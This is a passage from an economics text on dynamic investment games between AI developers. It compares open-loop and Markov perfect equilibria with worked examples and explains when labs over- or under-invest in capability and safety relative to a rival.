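### Rules that jump

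Jumps also create a technical problem for models of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms race except where capability exactly equals safety, and this strategy allows them either to keep pace with safety from that point or to race past it. Suppose capability starts at 0 and safety at 1, and that safety grows by half a unit a year while racing firms gain one unit a year. Capability catches up with safety after two years, when both are at 2. Two years later, capability is 3 if the firms kept pace with safety and 4 if they raced past it.

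To handle this, Fudenberg and Koh allow, at each state, any average of the speeds that the strategies prescribe there and at states arbitrarily close by. At the threshold this means any speed from 0.5 to 1, so both paths are allowed. Each firm then values the strategies by the allowed path that is best for it, and a path counts as an equilibrium outcome only if it is best for both firms. Jaakkola and Wagener also use the best path, but under their convention the speed at a single isolated point has no effect. In this example, that would leave only the path on which the firms race through the threshold.

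A modeller can avoid the ambiguity by specifying what the firms do just beyond the threshold. Suppose they race when capability is below safety and pause when it is above. Capability then gains half a unit a year on safety when it is below and loses half a unit a year when it is above. Jaakkola and Wagener treat this kind of situation as the limit of faster and faster switching. In that limit, the firms race half the time and pause half the time, so capability grows by an average of 0.5 units a year, the same rate as safety, and stays at the threshold under either convention.

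## Why the two equilibria differ, and when they agree

In both kinds of equilibrium, a developer keeps investing until the next unit of capability costs as much as it is worth. With open-loop schedules, the unit is worth only the profit it earns. With Markov strategies, the developer also gains or loses because its rival will react to the larger stock. This extra gain or loss, called the strategic term, raised the long-run stock only from 100 to 101.5 in the example with the burnt data centres, but it can be much larger, and in some races it is negative.

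### A race with two periods

Suppose two players each choose an early investment xᵢ at the same time. Each then sees what the other has built and chooses a late investment yᵢ. (Here y is late investment in the same stock, not investment in safety.) The final stock is Kᵢ = xᵢ + yᵢ, and player i's payoff is π(Kᵢ, Kⱼ) − C(xᵢ) − C(yᵢ).

In the late period there is nobody left to influence, so each player invests until C′(yᵢ) = ∂π/∂Kᵢ. Now go back to the early period and let player i build one more small unit. The unit adds ∂π/∂Kᵢ to its profit. It may also lead player i to build less later, but that makes no difference at the margin, because the last late unit costs exactly what it brings in. Finally, it changes the rival's late investment by dyⱼ/dxᵢ, and each unit of that change is worth ∂π/∂Kⱼ to player i. The conditions for early investment are therefore:

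Open-loop: C′(xᵢ) = ∂π/∂Kᵢ

With observation: C′(xᵢ) = ∂π/∂Kᵢ + (∂π/∂Kⱼ) × (dyⱼ/dxᵢ)

The product at the end is the strategic term. It is the effect of the rival's stock on player i's payoff, multiplied by the rival's reaction to player i's stock. If each unit of rival capability lowers a lab's payoff by $30 million, and each unit the lab builds early makes the rival build 0.2 fewer units, then each early unit is worth an extra $6 million to the lab.

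If an increase in player i's stock makes the rival's own next unit less valuable, the rival reacts by building less, and economists call the two investments strategic substitutes. If the increase makes that unit more valuable, the rival builds more, and the investments are strategic complements.

For the two equilibria to differ, the cost per unit must also rise with how much a player builds at once. If every unit cost the same regardless of when or how many a player built, player i would end up with the same final stock whether or not it started early, so the rival would have nothing to react to.

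### The same term in continuous time

In a continuous race the rival reacts at every moment, and whatever it adds or leaves out affects its stock for years. At a steady state, where the stocks have stopped changing, the conditions become:

Open-loop: (r + δ)C′(xᵢ) = ∂π/∂Kᵢ

Markov perfect: (r + δ)C′(xᵢ) = ∂π/∂Kᵢ + (∂π/∂Kⱼ) × (∂φⱼ/∂Kᵢ) / (r + δ − ∂φⱼ/∂Kⱼ)

The numerator is the same product as before, with the slope of the rival's rule φⱼ as the reaction. The denominator accounts for how long a change in the rival's stock matters. A unit the rival does not build matters less as time passes because player i discounts the future, the unit would have worn out anyway, and a rival with a smaller stock usually invests more and gradually makes up the loss.

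*Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Jun and Vives, 2004) derives this condition for two firms whose stocks do not depreciate. The version with depreciation follows from the equations in *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) for a family of models that includes the running example.

In that example both stocks settle at 101.5, where an extra unit directly earns a developer about $296 million a year. Each unit the rival holds costs the developer $102 million a year, and dividing this by 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.0335 gives a total loss of $553 million. For every unit the developer adds, the rival invests 0.0158 units a year less, so the strategic term is worth about $9 million a year, or 3 percent of the direct gain.

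The term shrinks if players are impatient. Jun and Vives show that as the discount rate rises without limit, the Markov perfect steady state approaches the open-loop one. Lowering adjustment costs does not have the same effect in their linear equilibrium. A rival with lower adjustment costs reacts more strongly to player i's stock but also corrects its own stock faster, so the term's numerator and denominator grow together and a gap remains however small the cost. In the two-period race, the gap in final stocks does vanish as the adjustment cost approaches zero, because nearly free adjustment in the last period removes the effect of anything built earlier.

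Sometimes the strategic term has the same effect as a change in the players' patience. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* identifies games in which the players' Markov perfect paths are the open-loop paths of the same game with a constant added to the discount rate. Players deplete a shared resource faster if they can react, because each expects the other to take part of what it leaves.

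### The sign rule

The signs of the two factors determine whether reacting makes players invest more or less. The rule also covers effects between one player's safety and the other's speed.

| Player i builds more | The rival reacts with | More of that rival stock | Strategic term | Player i's investment, compared with open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Less capability | Harms player i | (−)(−) = + | More capability |
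| Capability | More capability | Harms player i | (−)(+) = − | Less capability |
| Safety | Less safety | Helps player i | (+)(−) = − | Less safety |
| Safety | More safety | Helps player i | (+)(+) = + | More safety |
| Safety | More capability | Harms player i | (−)(+) = − | Less safety |
| Safety | Less capability | Harms player i | (−)(−) = + | More safety |
| Capability | Less safety | Helps player i | (+)(−) = − | Less capability |
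| Capability | More safety | Helps player i | (+)(+) = + | More capability |

So a developer over-invests in capability if its investment will discourage a rival it fears, and holds back if its investment will provoke that rival. It does too little safety work if its rival will free-ride on that work.

The last four rows are easy to overlook in a model that tracks only one kind of stock. Suppose a lab finds a way to make everyone's systems safer, and its rival responds to the lower risk by going faster. The lab then has a reason to do less safety research than it would if the rival's speed were fixed. If the rival were instead racing because it feared being attacked or dominated, visible safety work might reduce that fear and slow it down, which would give the lab a reason to do more.

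When each player has both kinds of stock, the strategic term for capability is the sum of two products, one for the rival's capability and one for the rival's safety. The two products can have opposite signs. For example, a lab that pulls ahead might discourage its rival from buying chips, which gives the lab a reason to invest more, but also panic the rival into cutting its safety budget, which gives the lab a reason to invest less. The net effect then depends on the sizes of the two products.

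"Over-invest" and "under-invest" here mean relative to the open-loop level, which is not an ideal. In one of Figuières's examples, two firms build production capacity, and each discourages the other from investing. Their long-run stocks are 10 each if they cooperate, 12.5 in open-loop equilibrium and 13.06 in Markov perfect equilibrium, so most of the excess over 10 arises without the strategic term. Even 10 is best only for the firms, which would be acting as a cartel, and their customers would prefer more capacity. Similarly, the level of safety that suits two AI developers best may not suit everyone else who would suffer in a disaster.

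Over-investment can also be an improvement. In another of Figuières's examples, two neighbouring jurisdictions build infrastructure that benefits both, and each builds more when the other does. His formulas give long-run stocks of 15 in open-loop equilibrium, about 22 in Markov perfect equilibrium and 60 with cooperation. (The paper's table gives 24 and 120 for the last two, which do not fit the formulas.) The Markov perfect stock counts as over-investment by the usual definition because it exceeds the open-loop stock, but it is still far below the cooperative level.

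Figuières proves that these examples are typical of his family of models, which have quadratic payoffs, identical players and linear rules. Reacting to each other brings players closer to their cooperative stocks than open-loop schedules do if they provoke or encourage each other, and takes them further away if they discourage each other. The first four rows help explain this. A player gets back part of the benefit it gives its rival if the rival responds to restraint with restraint, or to safety with safety, but it loses by its restraint if the rival responds by expanding.

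Steg finds that reactions can also help when firms make irreversible investments under uncertainty. If firms respond to current stocks, credible reactions deter them from rushing to invest ahead of each other, and waiting keeps some of its value. With simpler strategies, they fall into what Steg calls a preemption trap, where competition drives the net value of investing to zero.

### Top dogs and puppy dogs

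The sign rule goes back to Fudenberg and Tirole's *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984), which classifies the cases where a firm invests before competing with a rival. *Strategic Investment*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Glenn Ellison, presents these cases by whether the investment makes the firm "tough" (it hurts the rival) or "soft" (it helps the rival), and by whether the competition that follows involves strategic substitutes or strategic complements.

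A firm whose investment makes it tough over-invests if its rival will back off (the "top dog") and under-invests if its rival will fight back (the "puppy dog"). A firm whose investment makes it soft over-invests if its rival will respond in kind (the "fat cat") and under-invests if its rival will exploit it ("lean and hungry"). In the table, the developer that races to discourage its rival is a top dog, the one that avoids provoking its rival is a puppy dog, and the one that skimps on safety because of free-riding is lean and hungry.

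Ellison's benchmark is what the firm would invest if the rival could not observe it, which is the open-loop level. He also notes in his slides that the puppy dog strategy of holding back applies when the rival will compete in any case. If a firm can keep the rival out of the market altogether, it over-invests in being tough, even where a rival that had entered would fight back. A lab that could induce its competitors to abandon frontier AI might therefore race hard in conditions where it would otherwise hold back.

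The classification also assumes that an early investment affects the rival only through the later contest. *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999) shows that the division between substitutes and complements no longer holds if the investment directly shifts the rival's reactions. This could easily happen in AI, because developers buy from the same few suppliers. If one lab's early chip orders raise the price for the other, the other may build less, even though a stronger competitor would normally provoke it to build more. The rival's reaction still determines whether early investment is worthwhile, but a modeller can no longer predict that reaction from whether the labs' choices are classed as substitutes or complements.

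### How to tell which way the rival will react

Jun and Vives extended the taxonomy from two stages to an infinite horizon. They prove the sign rule for any stable, symmetric steady state of a Markov perfect equilibrium between two identical firms, provided that the corresponding one-off game has a single Nash equilibrium. The proof does not require the firms to follow linear rules. But applying the sign rule requires knowing how the rival reacts, which is itself part of the equilibrium, so a modeller seems to have to solve the whole game first.

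In Figuières's family of models, the slope of the linear rule has the same sign as the cross-derivative ∂²π/∂Kᵢ∂Kⱼ, which measures how one player's stock changes the value of the other's next unit. In the running example it is −0.001, so the developers discourage each other. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race, where a country's security depends on the square of the gap in weapons, the cross-derivative is positive, which is why the countries end up with fewer weapons when they can monitor each other.

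The shortcut works only for linear rules. In Dockner and Long's pollution game, each country emits less when pollution rises under the linear rule, but more under the non-linear rules that bring the outcome close to full cooperation. The strategic term therefore has opposite signs in two equilibria of the same game.

Even with linear rules, intuition from a one-off game can be wrong. Jun and Vives consider two firms that compete on price and for which changing output is expensive. The firms end up with lower prices than if neither could influence the other. A one-off game would suggest the opposite, because a price cut by one firm makes the other cut its price too, which gives both a reason to keep prices high. Over time, though, a firm that cuts its price takes customers from its rival. The smaller rival would find it expensive to grow back quickly, so it charges more in future. Both firms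 cut their prices to get this effect.

This reversal depends on which decisions are hard to change. When prices are costly to change instead, the firms encourage each other to keep them high. An analysis of an AI race therefore needs to look beyond a lab's immediate response to a rival's new model. The lab might respond by rushing out a release, but still have less money for its next training run because the rival had taken its customers.

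Jun and Vives also find that being slow to adjust can work like moving first. In their simulations, two firms compete on price, and one can change its price at almost no cost while the other cannot. The outcome is close to what would happen if the slow firm set its price first, because the slow firm cannot easily change its price and the other firm adapts to it. They credit an earlier study with the same result for firms that compete on output.

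### When the strategic term is zero

Because the term is a product, it disappears if either factor is zero.

The simplest case in which the two equilibria agree has payoffs that are linear in the stocks, such as π = aKᵢ − bKⱼ. An extra unit of player i's capability adds a per year to its payoff, whatever the rival has, so both players invest at the rate where C′(xᵢ) = a/(r + δ). That constant rate is both an open-loop equilibrium and a Markov perfect one. Because it doesn't depend on either stock, even an unexpected loss of the rival's capability would leave both players' investment unchanged. However large the harm b from the rival's capability, neither player can reduce it by influencing the other's investment.

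The result holds as long as the two stocks do not interact, even without full linearity. Suppose the running example's profit function ends in −0.1Kⱼ instead of −0.001KᵢKⱼ. The long-run stock is then 120 in both equilibria. If a fire destroyed one developer's data centres, that developer would still want to invest more than it had planned, so its original schedule would no longer be a best reply. The other developer would keep to its planned investment, so the strategic term stays at zero.

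Some modellers will choose a linear payoff for convenience, for instance by making each developer's benefit proportional to its lead. This assumption guarantees that commitment makes no difference to the equilibrium.

The same result holds in Reinganum's innovation race, for a different reason. Each new unit of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, so a firm that has tried a thousand ideas without success is no closer than one that has tried ten. As long as nobody has won, accumulated knowledge is worthless, and both factors in the strategic term are zero. Her formula for firms' equilibrium research rate depends on the date, the number of firms and the rewards for inventing and imitating, but not on any firm's stock of knowledge.

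### Many small players

The strategic term should also fade when there are many players and each has little influence. In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, first published in 1988, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) show that in two-stage games, closed-loop equilibria, in which players react to earlier play, converge to open-loop equilibria as players become more numerous and individually negligible. Their main condition is that second-stage play must depend continuously on what happened in the first stage.

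Without that condition, one small player's action could move everyone to a different equilibrium if all the others observe it and have agreed to respond. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which the two kinds of equilibrium remain different because players can observe each individual's actions, however small that individual is. An AI treaty with an inspectorate and automatic penalties would be designed so that even a small party's violation is observed and changes how the others act.

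How fast the gap closes depends on how quickly each player's influence shrinks. Suppose a lab's profit depends on its own capability and on the average capability of its rivals. With four rivals instead of one, each rival has about a quarter of the effect on the lab, and the lab has about a quarter of the effect on each rival. The product of these two effects is then about a sixteenth of what it was. The strategic term adds up this product over all four rivals, so it falls to roughly a quarter.

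Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, bound the gap between the two equilibria. Their players face random shocks, have quadratic costs and may differ from one another. "Open-loop" here means that players can adjust to the shocks but not to a rival's deviation. The two equilibria coincide in a reference game whose costs contain no products of different players' stocks, much as they do in the example with −0.1Kⱼ. Cohen and Jian prove that if the costs differ from those of the reference game by ε, the mean-square gap between the equilibria with N players is at most a constant times N³ε².

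If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N², the bound on the mean-square gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Going from 25 to 100 players would then cut the bound to a quarter, and the typical difference in stocks and investment that it allows to about half. But if ε shrinks much more slowly, as in the example where profit depends on the rivals' average, the bound grows as players are added. The true gap may well close in that example, since the bound is only a worst case, but this theorem does not prove it. The theorem also applies only when N is large enough, and a frontier AI race has a handful of serious competitors. So having five labs in a race instead of two is little reason to treat open-loop equilibrium as a good approximation.

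### AI races with constant discovery rates

A simple way to model an AI race is to assume that each developer's chance of making the decisive breakthrough in a given month depends only on how much research it does that month. With a single breakthrough and no other stocks, this is Reinganum's case. We can't use such a model to learn whether letting labs observe each other would speed up the race or slow it down, because its assumptions guarantee that it would do neither.

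The assumption is hard to believe for AI, because it implies that a lab founded last month is as likely to succeed next month as the current leader if both do the same amount of research. If better models, more data and experienced researchers make further progress easier, a developer's discovery rate rises with its capability stock, and developers have a reason to watch one another's stocks.

In one model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, two firms research at a fixed intensity, and their discovery rates rise with experience. Either firm could make a profit alone, but both would lose money if they raced to the end. One firm has a head start. If both stayed in, it would be the first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable even against a competitor. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out at once, however small the lead. With open-loop commitments,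 however, there is also an equilibrium in which the follower stays in and the leader quits, because the leader takes its rival's commitment as given.

Followers do not always give up when the discovery rate rises. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, also drops the memoryless assumption and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up. A firm's stock of knowledge can therefore discourage its rival or spur it on, and the sign of the strategic term depends on details of the research process that nobody has measured well for AI.

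A modeller can keep constant rates and still allow for reactions by requiring several breakthroughs instead of one. The number of breakthroughs each developer has made is then a stock, as in Stafford and Trager's model. Each breakthrough changes both developers' prospects, and therefore how much research they want to do, even if the next one is no easier to make.

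## Over-investing in capability to discourage a rival

A developer that builds a lot of capacity early can make expansion less attractive to its rival. If the capacity will still be running next year, the rival expects stiffer competition and lower earnings on each unit it adds. In the sign table, this is the case where a developer builds more capability because its rival will respond with less. When both developers reason this way, they both build early to discourage each other and end up worse off.

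### A worked example

Take the earlier two-period race, with early investment xᵢ, late investment yᵢ and final stock Kᵢ = xᵢ + yᵢ. Suppose player i's payoff, in millions of dollars, is

Kᵢ(385 − Kᵢ − Kⱼ) − xᵢ²/2 − yᵢ²/2

The term in brackets is the return on each unit of capability, and it falls by one for every unit that either player holds. The last two terms are the costs of investment, which rise with the square of the amount invested, so a given total costs least when it is spread evenly over the two periods.

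With open-loop schedules, an extra unit earns player i 385 − 2Kᵢ − Kⱼ whether it is built early or late. Its marginal cost is xᵢ if built early and yᵢ if built late, so player i invests the same amount in both periods. Since the players are identical, 385 − 3K = K/2, so each ends up with K = 110, with 55 built early and 55 late. Each earns 110 × 165 = 18,150 and spends 3,025, which leaves 15,125.

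If the players can observe each other, the late period has to be solved first. Each player then invests until

yᵢ = 385 − 2(xᵢ + yᵢ) − (xⱼ + yⱼ)

Solving this together with the rival's matching equation gives the rival's late investment in terms of what both built early:

yⱼ = (770 − xᵢ − 5xⱼ)/8

The rival's reaction to player i's early investment is therefore −1/8. For every eight units that player i adds early, the rival later builds one unit less. Each unit the rival does not build is worth Kᵢ to player i, because it raises earnings by one on every unit player i holds. The strategic term is Kᵢ/8, and the condition for early investment becomes

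xᵢ = 385 − 2Kᵢ − Kⱼ + Kᵢ/8

Late investment still satisfies yᵢ = 385 − 2Kᵢ − Kⱼ. For identical players, the solution is 63 early and 49 late.

| | Early investment | Late investment | Final stock | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players maximise their joint payoff | 42.8 | 42.8 | 85.6 | 16,469 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 55 | 55 | 110 | 15,125 |
| Markov perfect equilibrium | 63 | 49 | 112 | 14,847 |

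The Markov perfect equilibrium differs from the open-loop equilibrium mainly in the timing of investment. Early investment is 15 percent higher, late investment is 11 percent lower, and the final stock is less than 2 percent higher. The early increase could matter more for safety than the change in the final stock. If the pace of safety research doesn't depend on capability investment, 63 units of capability arrive when there has been time to prepare for only 55.

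Each player loses 278 compared with the open-loop equilibrium. Of this, 118 is lost earnings, because both players have more capability but compete for the same customers. Another 111 is the cost of the larger stocks, and the remaining 49 is the cost of concentrating investment in the first period.

Neither player can avoid the loss by holding back alone. Suppose both plan to build 55 early, but one builds 63 instead. That player then builds 50 late, and its rival builds 54. The final stocks are 113 and 109, and the payoffs are about 15,185 and 14,797. The first player gains 60 by building more. Its rival would have done better to build 63 as well, which would have given both 14,847. The incentives are the same as in the first fast-or-slow game.

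### The original results

Economists first studied this kind of investment as a way for established firms to keep newcomers out. Spence (1977) argued that firms could do so by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stood idle. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible. But the firms in this model chose their capital only once. *Competition in Tangible Variables*, a survey of the field, calls it very restrictive to assume that an established firm cannot invest after a competitor enters.

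In *Investment Strategy and Growth in a New Market* (1979), Spence let firms build up capital over time, subject to physical and financial limits on how fast they could grow. A firm can invest pre-emptively if it enters early or is able to grow quickly. The result resembles Heinrich von Stackelberg's leader-follower model, in which the leader chooses a large output and the follower serves the rest of the market.

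Later authors disagree about what the firms in Spence's 1979 model can commit to. Fershtman and de Zeeuw (1991), in *Capital accumulation and entry deterrence*, write that Spence ruled out commitments to future investment. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, classifies the model as having open-loop strategies. On either reading, the leader's advantage comes from capital it has already installed.

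Fudenberg and Tirole's *Capital as a Commitment* (1983) analysed this kind of race using Markov perfect equilibrium. By Fershtman and de Zeeuw's account, it found a whole set of these equilibria, then selected one by letting the firms coordinate and adding an argument that Fershtman and de Zeeuw call ad hoc. So irreversible capital alone did not yield a single prediction of how much firms would build.

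*Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model* (Reynolds, 1987) directly compares the two equilibrium concepts. Firms in this model can reverse their investments, but changing capacity quickly is expensive. Capital depreciates, and profits have the same form as in the 385 example. Reynolds showed that in the feedback equilibrium each firm invests less when its rival has more capacity. This gives both firms a reason to expand pre-emptively, so their long-run capacities are greater than when they commit to investment paths in advance.

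The two developers with the burnt data centres are playing a game of this type. The excess in their case was only 1.5 percent, but it can be larger. If capital does not wear out, Fershtman and de Zeeuw's equations for the Reynolds game imply that the excess approaches 11 percent as adjustment costs become very small.

At the other extreme, as adjustment costs grow without limit, the excess disappears. Novy-Marx points out that long-run capacity in the Reynolds model then tends to its open-loop level. Maskin and Tirole, in *A theory of dynamic oligopoly, III*, get a similar result for firms that take turns to move. High adjustment costs make a firm's capacity a stronger commitment, but they also make it expensive for the rival to respond. A developer can therefore discourage a rival only if it will not undo its own capacity and the rival can still change its plans.

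Maskin and Tirole (1988) point out in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* that any response to a rival's move is pointless if the rival will have moved again by the time the response takes effect. They then study a market where fixed costs are so high that only one firm can make a profit. Unless firms care very little about the future, the active firm keeps the other out by holding more capacity than a monopolist with no potential competitor would. The more patient the firms are, the more capacity this takes, and in the limit the active firm's profit falls to zero. A lab could likewise shut out its competitors but use up most of the gain in doing so.

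An established firm can sometimes deter a rival by being able to expand, without building any extra capacity. Fershtman and de Zeeuw consider a newcomer that needs time to prepare its entry. If the established firm would respond by building enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, and could do so in time, even a small cost of preparing stops the newcomer from trying. The established firm can then behave like an ordinary monopolist. If the preparation period is short, however, the established firm might prefer to let the newcomer in, because building quickly is expensive.

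### Laggards who give up

In the 385 example, neither player gets ahead, and both keep investing to the end. This changes when the players compete for an indivisible prize and one starts closer to it. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study two players competing for such a prize, which goes to whoever reaches the finishing line first. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it, if at all, only in the first stage of the race. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go.

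Discouraging a rival may not always make the race faster. A leader may invest heavily at the start to put its lead out of reach, but once the laggard has no hope of catching up, the leader can develop at whatever pace it prefers.

The result is less stark when progress is uncertain. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. Early investment can therefore lead to less intense competition later if it opens up a gap, but not if both players invest early and stay level, as in the 385 example.

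Both models assume that second place is worth nothing. A lab that comes second in AI may still have a profitable business, which makes it less likely to quit, and a state that comes second may have strong reasons to continue.

### Can the follower pre-empt the leader?

In a passage of the 1979 paper that Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis quote, Spence warned that uncertainty might change the paper's conclusions. Novy-Marx goes further and argues that a leader can profitably close off a market by over-investing only under the unrealistic conditions that demand never grows or fluctuates and capital never wears out.

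Under those conditions, the usual result holds if demand is elastic, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by more than 1 percent. If sales rise by 2 percent, a leader that moves first gets 58 percent of the market under Novy-Marx's formulas. At that point, the follower builds about 0.27 fewer units for each extra unit the leader builds. Investment then stops for good because nothing creates a need for more.

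If demand grows or capital wears out, there is always another unit to build, and the firms compete over who will build it. The smaller firm has an advantage because new capacity lowers the price of everything a firm already sells, and the smaller firm sells less. It is therefore willing to invest at a lower market price, and can do so just before the larger firm would. If the larger firm still gains some market share, the smaller one lowers the price at which it will next invest just enough to cancel that gain.

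In the equilibrium Novy-Marx concentrates on, a firm with a head start builds nothing until the smaller firm has caught up. Once they are level, a small change in one firm's capacity does not affect the other's investment, so the strategic term is zero and the firms build exactly what they would build with open-loop strategies.

Novy-Marx does not claim that firms must reach that outcome. The same game also has equilibria in which competition eliminates all profit above the cost of capital, and one in which the two firms together build only as much as a monopolist would. This last equilibrium is fragile because each firm must immediately match any expansion by the other. If they observe each other's capacity with even a tiny error, they set off a burst of building that takes them to the open-loop level.

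The list of unrealistic conditions does not fully explain the reversal, because capital depreciates in Reynolds's model too and firms there still over-invest. Uncertainty alone does not remove the incentive either, since the price-cutting equilibrium in Jun and Vives's model survives the addition of random shocks that average zero. A more important difference seems to be the cost of building quickly. Novy-Marx's firms can add any amount of capacity instantly at a constant price per unit, so the follower can add capacity just before the leader does. Reynolds's firms pay more per unit the faster they build, so a follower cannot catch up cheaply.

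Steg also assumes that firms build instantly at a constant cost per unit. If they invest whenever the market price reaches some fixed level, they fall into the preemption trap mentioned earlier, because each wants to build any profitable unit before the other does.

Firms do better if the price that triggers investment depends on the larger firm's stock. Under Steg's rule, this price falls towards the break-even level as the larger firm grows. A firm that builds too much therefore makes both firms invest at lower prices later, which reduces its own profits. As in Novy-Marx's model, the smaller firm catches up first, and then both grow together.

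But these reactions reduce pre-emption without eliminating it. Suppose the break-even price is 100 and the elasticity of demand is 2. Firms with open-loop strategies would wait for a price of 133 before investing. Under the most restrained of Steg's rules, the trigger also starts at 133, but it falls to 117 by the time the larger firm has doubled its stock. The firms cannot keep waiting for 133, because if one does not build, the other will. So Steg's credible reactions make the race milder than simple price triggers do, but never milder than open-loop commitment.

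### Computing capacity and model capability

A developer's early investment has to last if it is to discourage a rival. Suppose half of the early capacity in the 385 example is obsolete by the time it earns anything. The players then build 5.4 extra units early instead of 8, and their final stocks exceed the open-loop level by 0.7 units instead of 2. Chips that are outdated within a few years do little to discourage a rival whose data centre will open after that, but buildings and power connections last longer.

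The capacity also has to be hard to put to another use. Maskin and Tirole give installed capital with little scrap value as an example of a commitment. A lab that can easily rent out its computing power is less committed to using it against its rivals, and renting it to one of them would strengthen the rival it hoped to discourage. A trained model is harder to turn into something else, but it works as a commitment only while it stays competitive.

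The rival must also see the investment before making its own decision. Large construction projects are hard to hide, whereas a lab can keep a new model or training method secret for some time. A secret breakthrough may still be valuable, but it cannot discourage rivals until they learn of it. A lab that wants to discourage rivals therefore has a reason to announce its plans early and perhaps exaggerate them. Rivals then have a reason to discount the announcements until they see construction under way.

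Finally, over-investing discourages a rival only if it lowers the rival's return on further investment. It does in the 385 example, because the two players sell to the same customers and each unit lowers what the other units earn. But even in an ordinary market, a leader's expansion can make its rival build more, as it can in Novy-Marx's model when demand is inelastic. Expansion lowers the price, but it also shrinks the rival's share of the market, so the rival loses less on its existing sales when it adds capacity itself. If a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by only two thirds of a percent, then for two firms of equal size, each extra unit that one builds leads the other to build a third of a unit more.

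Leaked knowledge can have the same effect. A lab that releases a better model may take its rival's customers, but it may also make the rival's next training run more valuable if the rival can learn from the model. Fear can also have this effect, because a government that expects a rival's lead in AI to threaten its security may value an extra unit of capability more the further behind it falls. In these cases, building early to discourage the rival would lead it to invest more.

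## Holding back to avoid provoking a rival

Some rivals respond to a build-up by building more themselves. Smith's historical example is Britain's policy before the First World War of having a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. A country with one of those two navies could expect Britain to match each ship it added, which would cancel part of the advantage. A planner who foresaw this had a reason to build fewer ships, unlike one who took the British programme as fixed.

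In this case from the sign table, a developer builds less capability because building more would lead its rival to build more too. This typically happens when each developer cares about its position relative to the other.

### Two players who both want a lead

Take the two-period race again, but suppose player i's payoff is now

−(Kᵢ − Kⱼ − 3)²/2 − xᵢ²/2 − yᵢ²/2

Each player wants to finish three units ahead and loses more the further it finishes from that target. They cannot both succeed, and because they are identical, they tie.

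With open-loop schedules, one more unit is worth 3 − (Kᵢ − Kⱼ) to player i, which is 3 when the players are level. The marginal cost is xᵢ in the early period and yᵢ in the late one, so each player builds 3 units in each period and ends up with 6. Each player loses 4.5 from missing the target and another 4.5 from investment in each period, for a payoff of −13.5.

If the players can observe each other, each invests in the late period until

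yᵢ = 3 − (xᵢ + yᵢ) + (xⱼ + yⱼ)

Solving this together with the rival's matching equation gives

yⱼ = 3 + (xᵢ − xⱼ)/3

For every three units that player i adds early, the rival builds one more unit later. When the players are level, each rival unit lowers player i's payoff by 3, so the strategic term is −3 × 1/3 = −1. An early unit is therefore worth 2 instead of 3. Each player builds 2 units early and 3 late, ends with 5, and has a payoff of −4.5 − 2 − 4.5 = −11. Their joint payoff would be highest if neither built anything, which would give each −4.5.

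Here a player that builds less early on helps both itself and its rival, whereas in the 385 example a player that built more early on gained at its rival's expense. If both plan to build 3 early on but one visibly builds only 2, that player's payoff rises from −13.5 to about −13.1, and its rival's rises to −11.6.

Suppose player i's early investment is public but its rival's is secret. In equilibrium, player i builds about 2.1 early and its rival builds about 2.8, and their payoffs are about −12.6 and −11.6. Both payoffs are higher than when both investments are secret, so player i would choose to make its investment public even if its rival's stayed secret.

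### Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw work out the continuous version for two countries, the West, which has a market economy, and the East, which has a planned one. People in both care about consumption, leisure and defence. Weapons improve defence, but the taxes or labour needed to produce them reduce consumption and leisure. Both governments face the same trade-off despite their different economic systems, because the West can raise money through lump-sum taxes, which don't distort anyone's choices.

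Defence depends only on the gap between the two weapon stocks, so an equal increase on both sides leaves each country exactly as secure as before. In the notation used here, country i's payoff each year is

−θ₂xᵢ²/2 − θ₄(Kᵢ − Kⱼ − m)²/2

where m is the lead each country wants, θ₄ is how much it cares about missing that lead, and θ₂ is how costly it finds investment. The full model has another parameter, θ₁, for the level of public spending a country would choose for its own sake. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw suggest setting it to zero so that stocks cannot become negative, and the example below does so. Stocks follow the usual equation of motion, with depreciation δ.

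If the countries cooperated and gave each other equal weight, they would stop investing and let their weapons wear out. This would not last without enforcement, because either country could gain by building while the other did not.

In the open-loop equilibrium, each country invests until the marginal cost θ₂xᵢ equals the shadow value λᵢ. When the stocks are equal, one more weapon is worth θ₄m a year, so the shadow value is constant at θ₄m/(r + δ). Investment is therefore

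xᵢ = θ₄m / [θ₂(r + δ)]

With θ₂, θ₄ and m all equal to 1, a discount rate of 0.05 and depreciation of 0.10, this is 1/0.15, or about 6.67 a year.

For the Markov perfect equilibrium, suppose that both countries follow a linear rule:

xᵢ = g + k(Kⱼ − Kᵢ)

Each country invests g when the stocks are equal and k more for every weapon by which it is behind. Substituting this into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and matching the terms in the squared gap gives a condition for k:

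3k² + (r + 2δ)k − θ₄/θ₂ = 0

With the same numbers, 3k² + 0.25k − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is k = (√12.0625 − 0.25)/6, or about 0.537. Matching the remaining terms then gives

g = θ₄m / [θ₂(r + δ + k)]

This is the open-loop formula with k added to the denominator. Investment is 1/(0.15 + 0.537), or about 1.46 a year.

The difference comes from the strategic term. A weapon has a direct benefit to its owner of 1 a year, but it also leads the rival to invest 0.537 more a year. That response reduces the benefit by 0.537/(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.537), or 0.78 a year. This leaves 0.22 a year, and 0.22/0.15 is again about 1.46.

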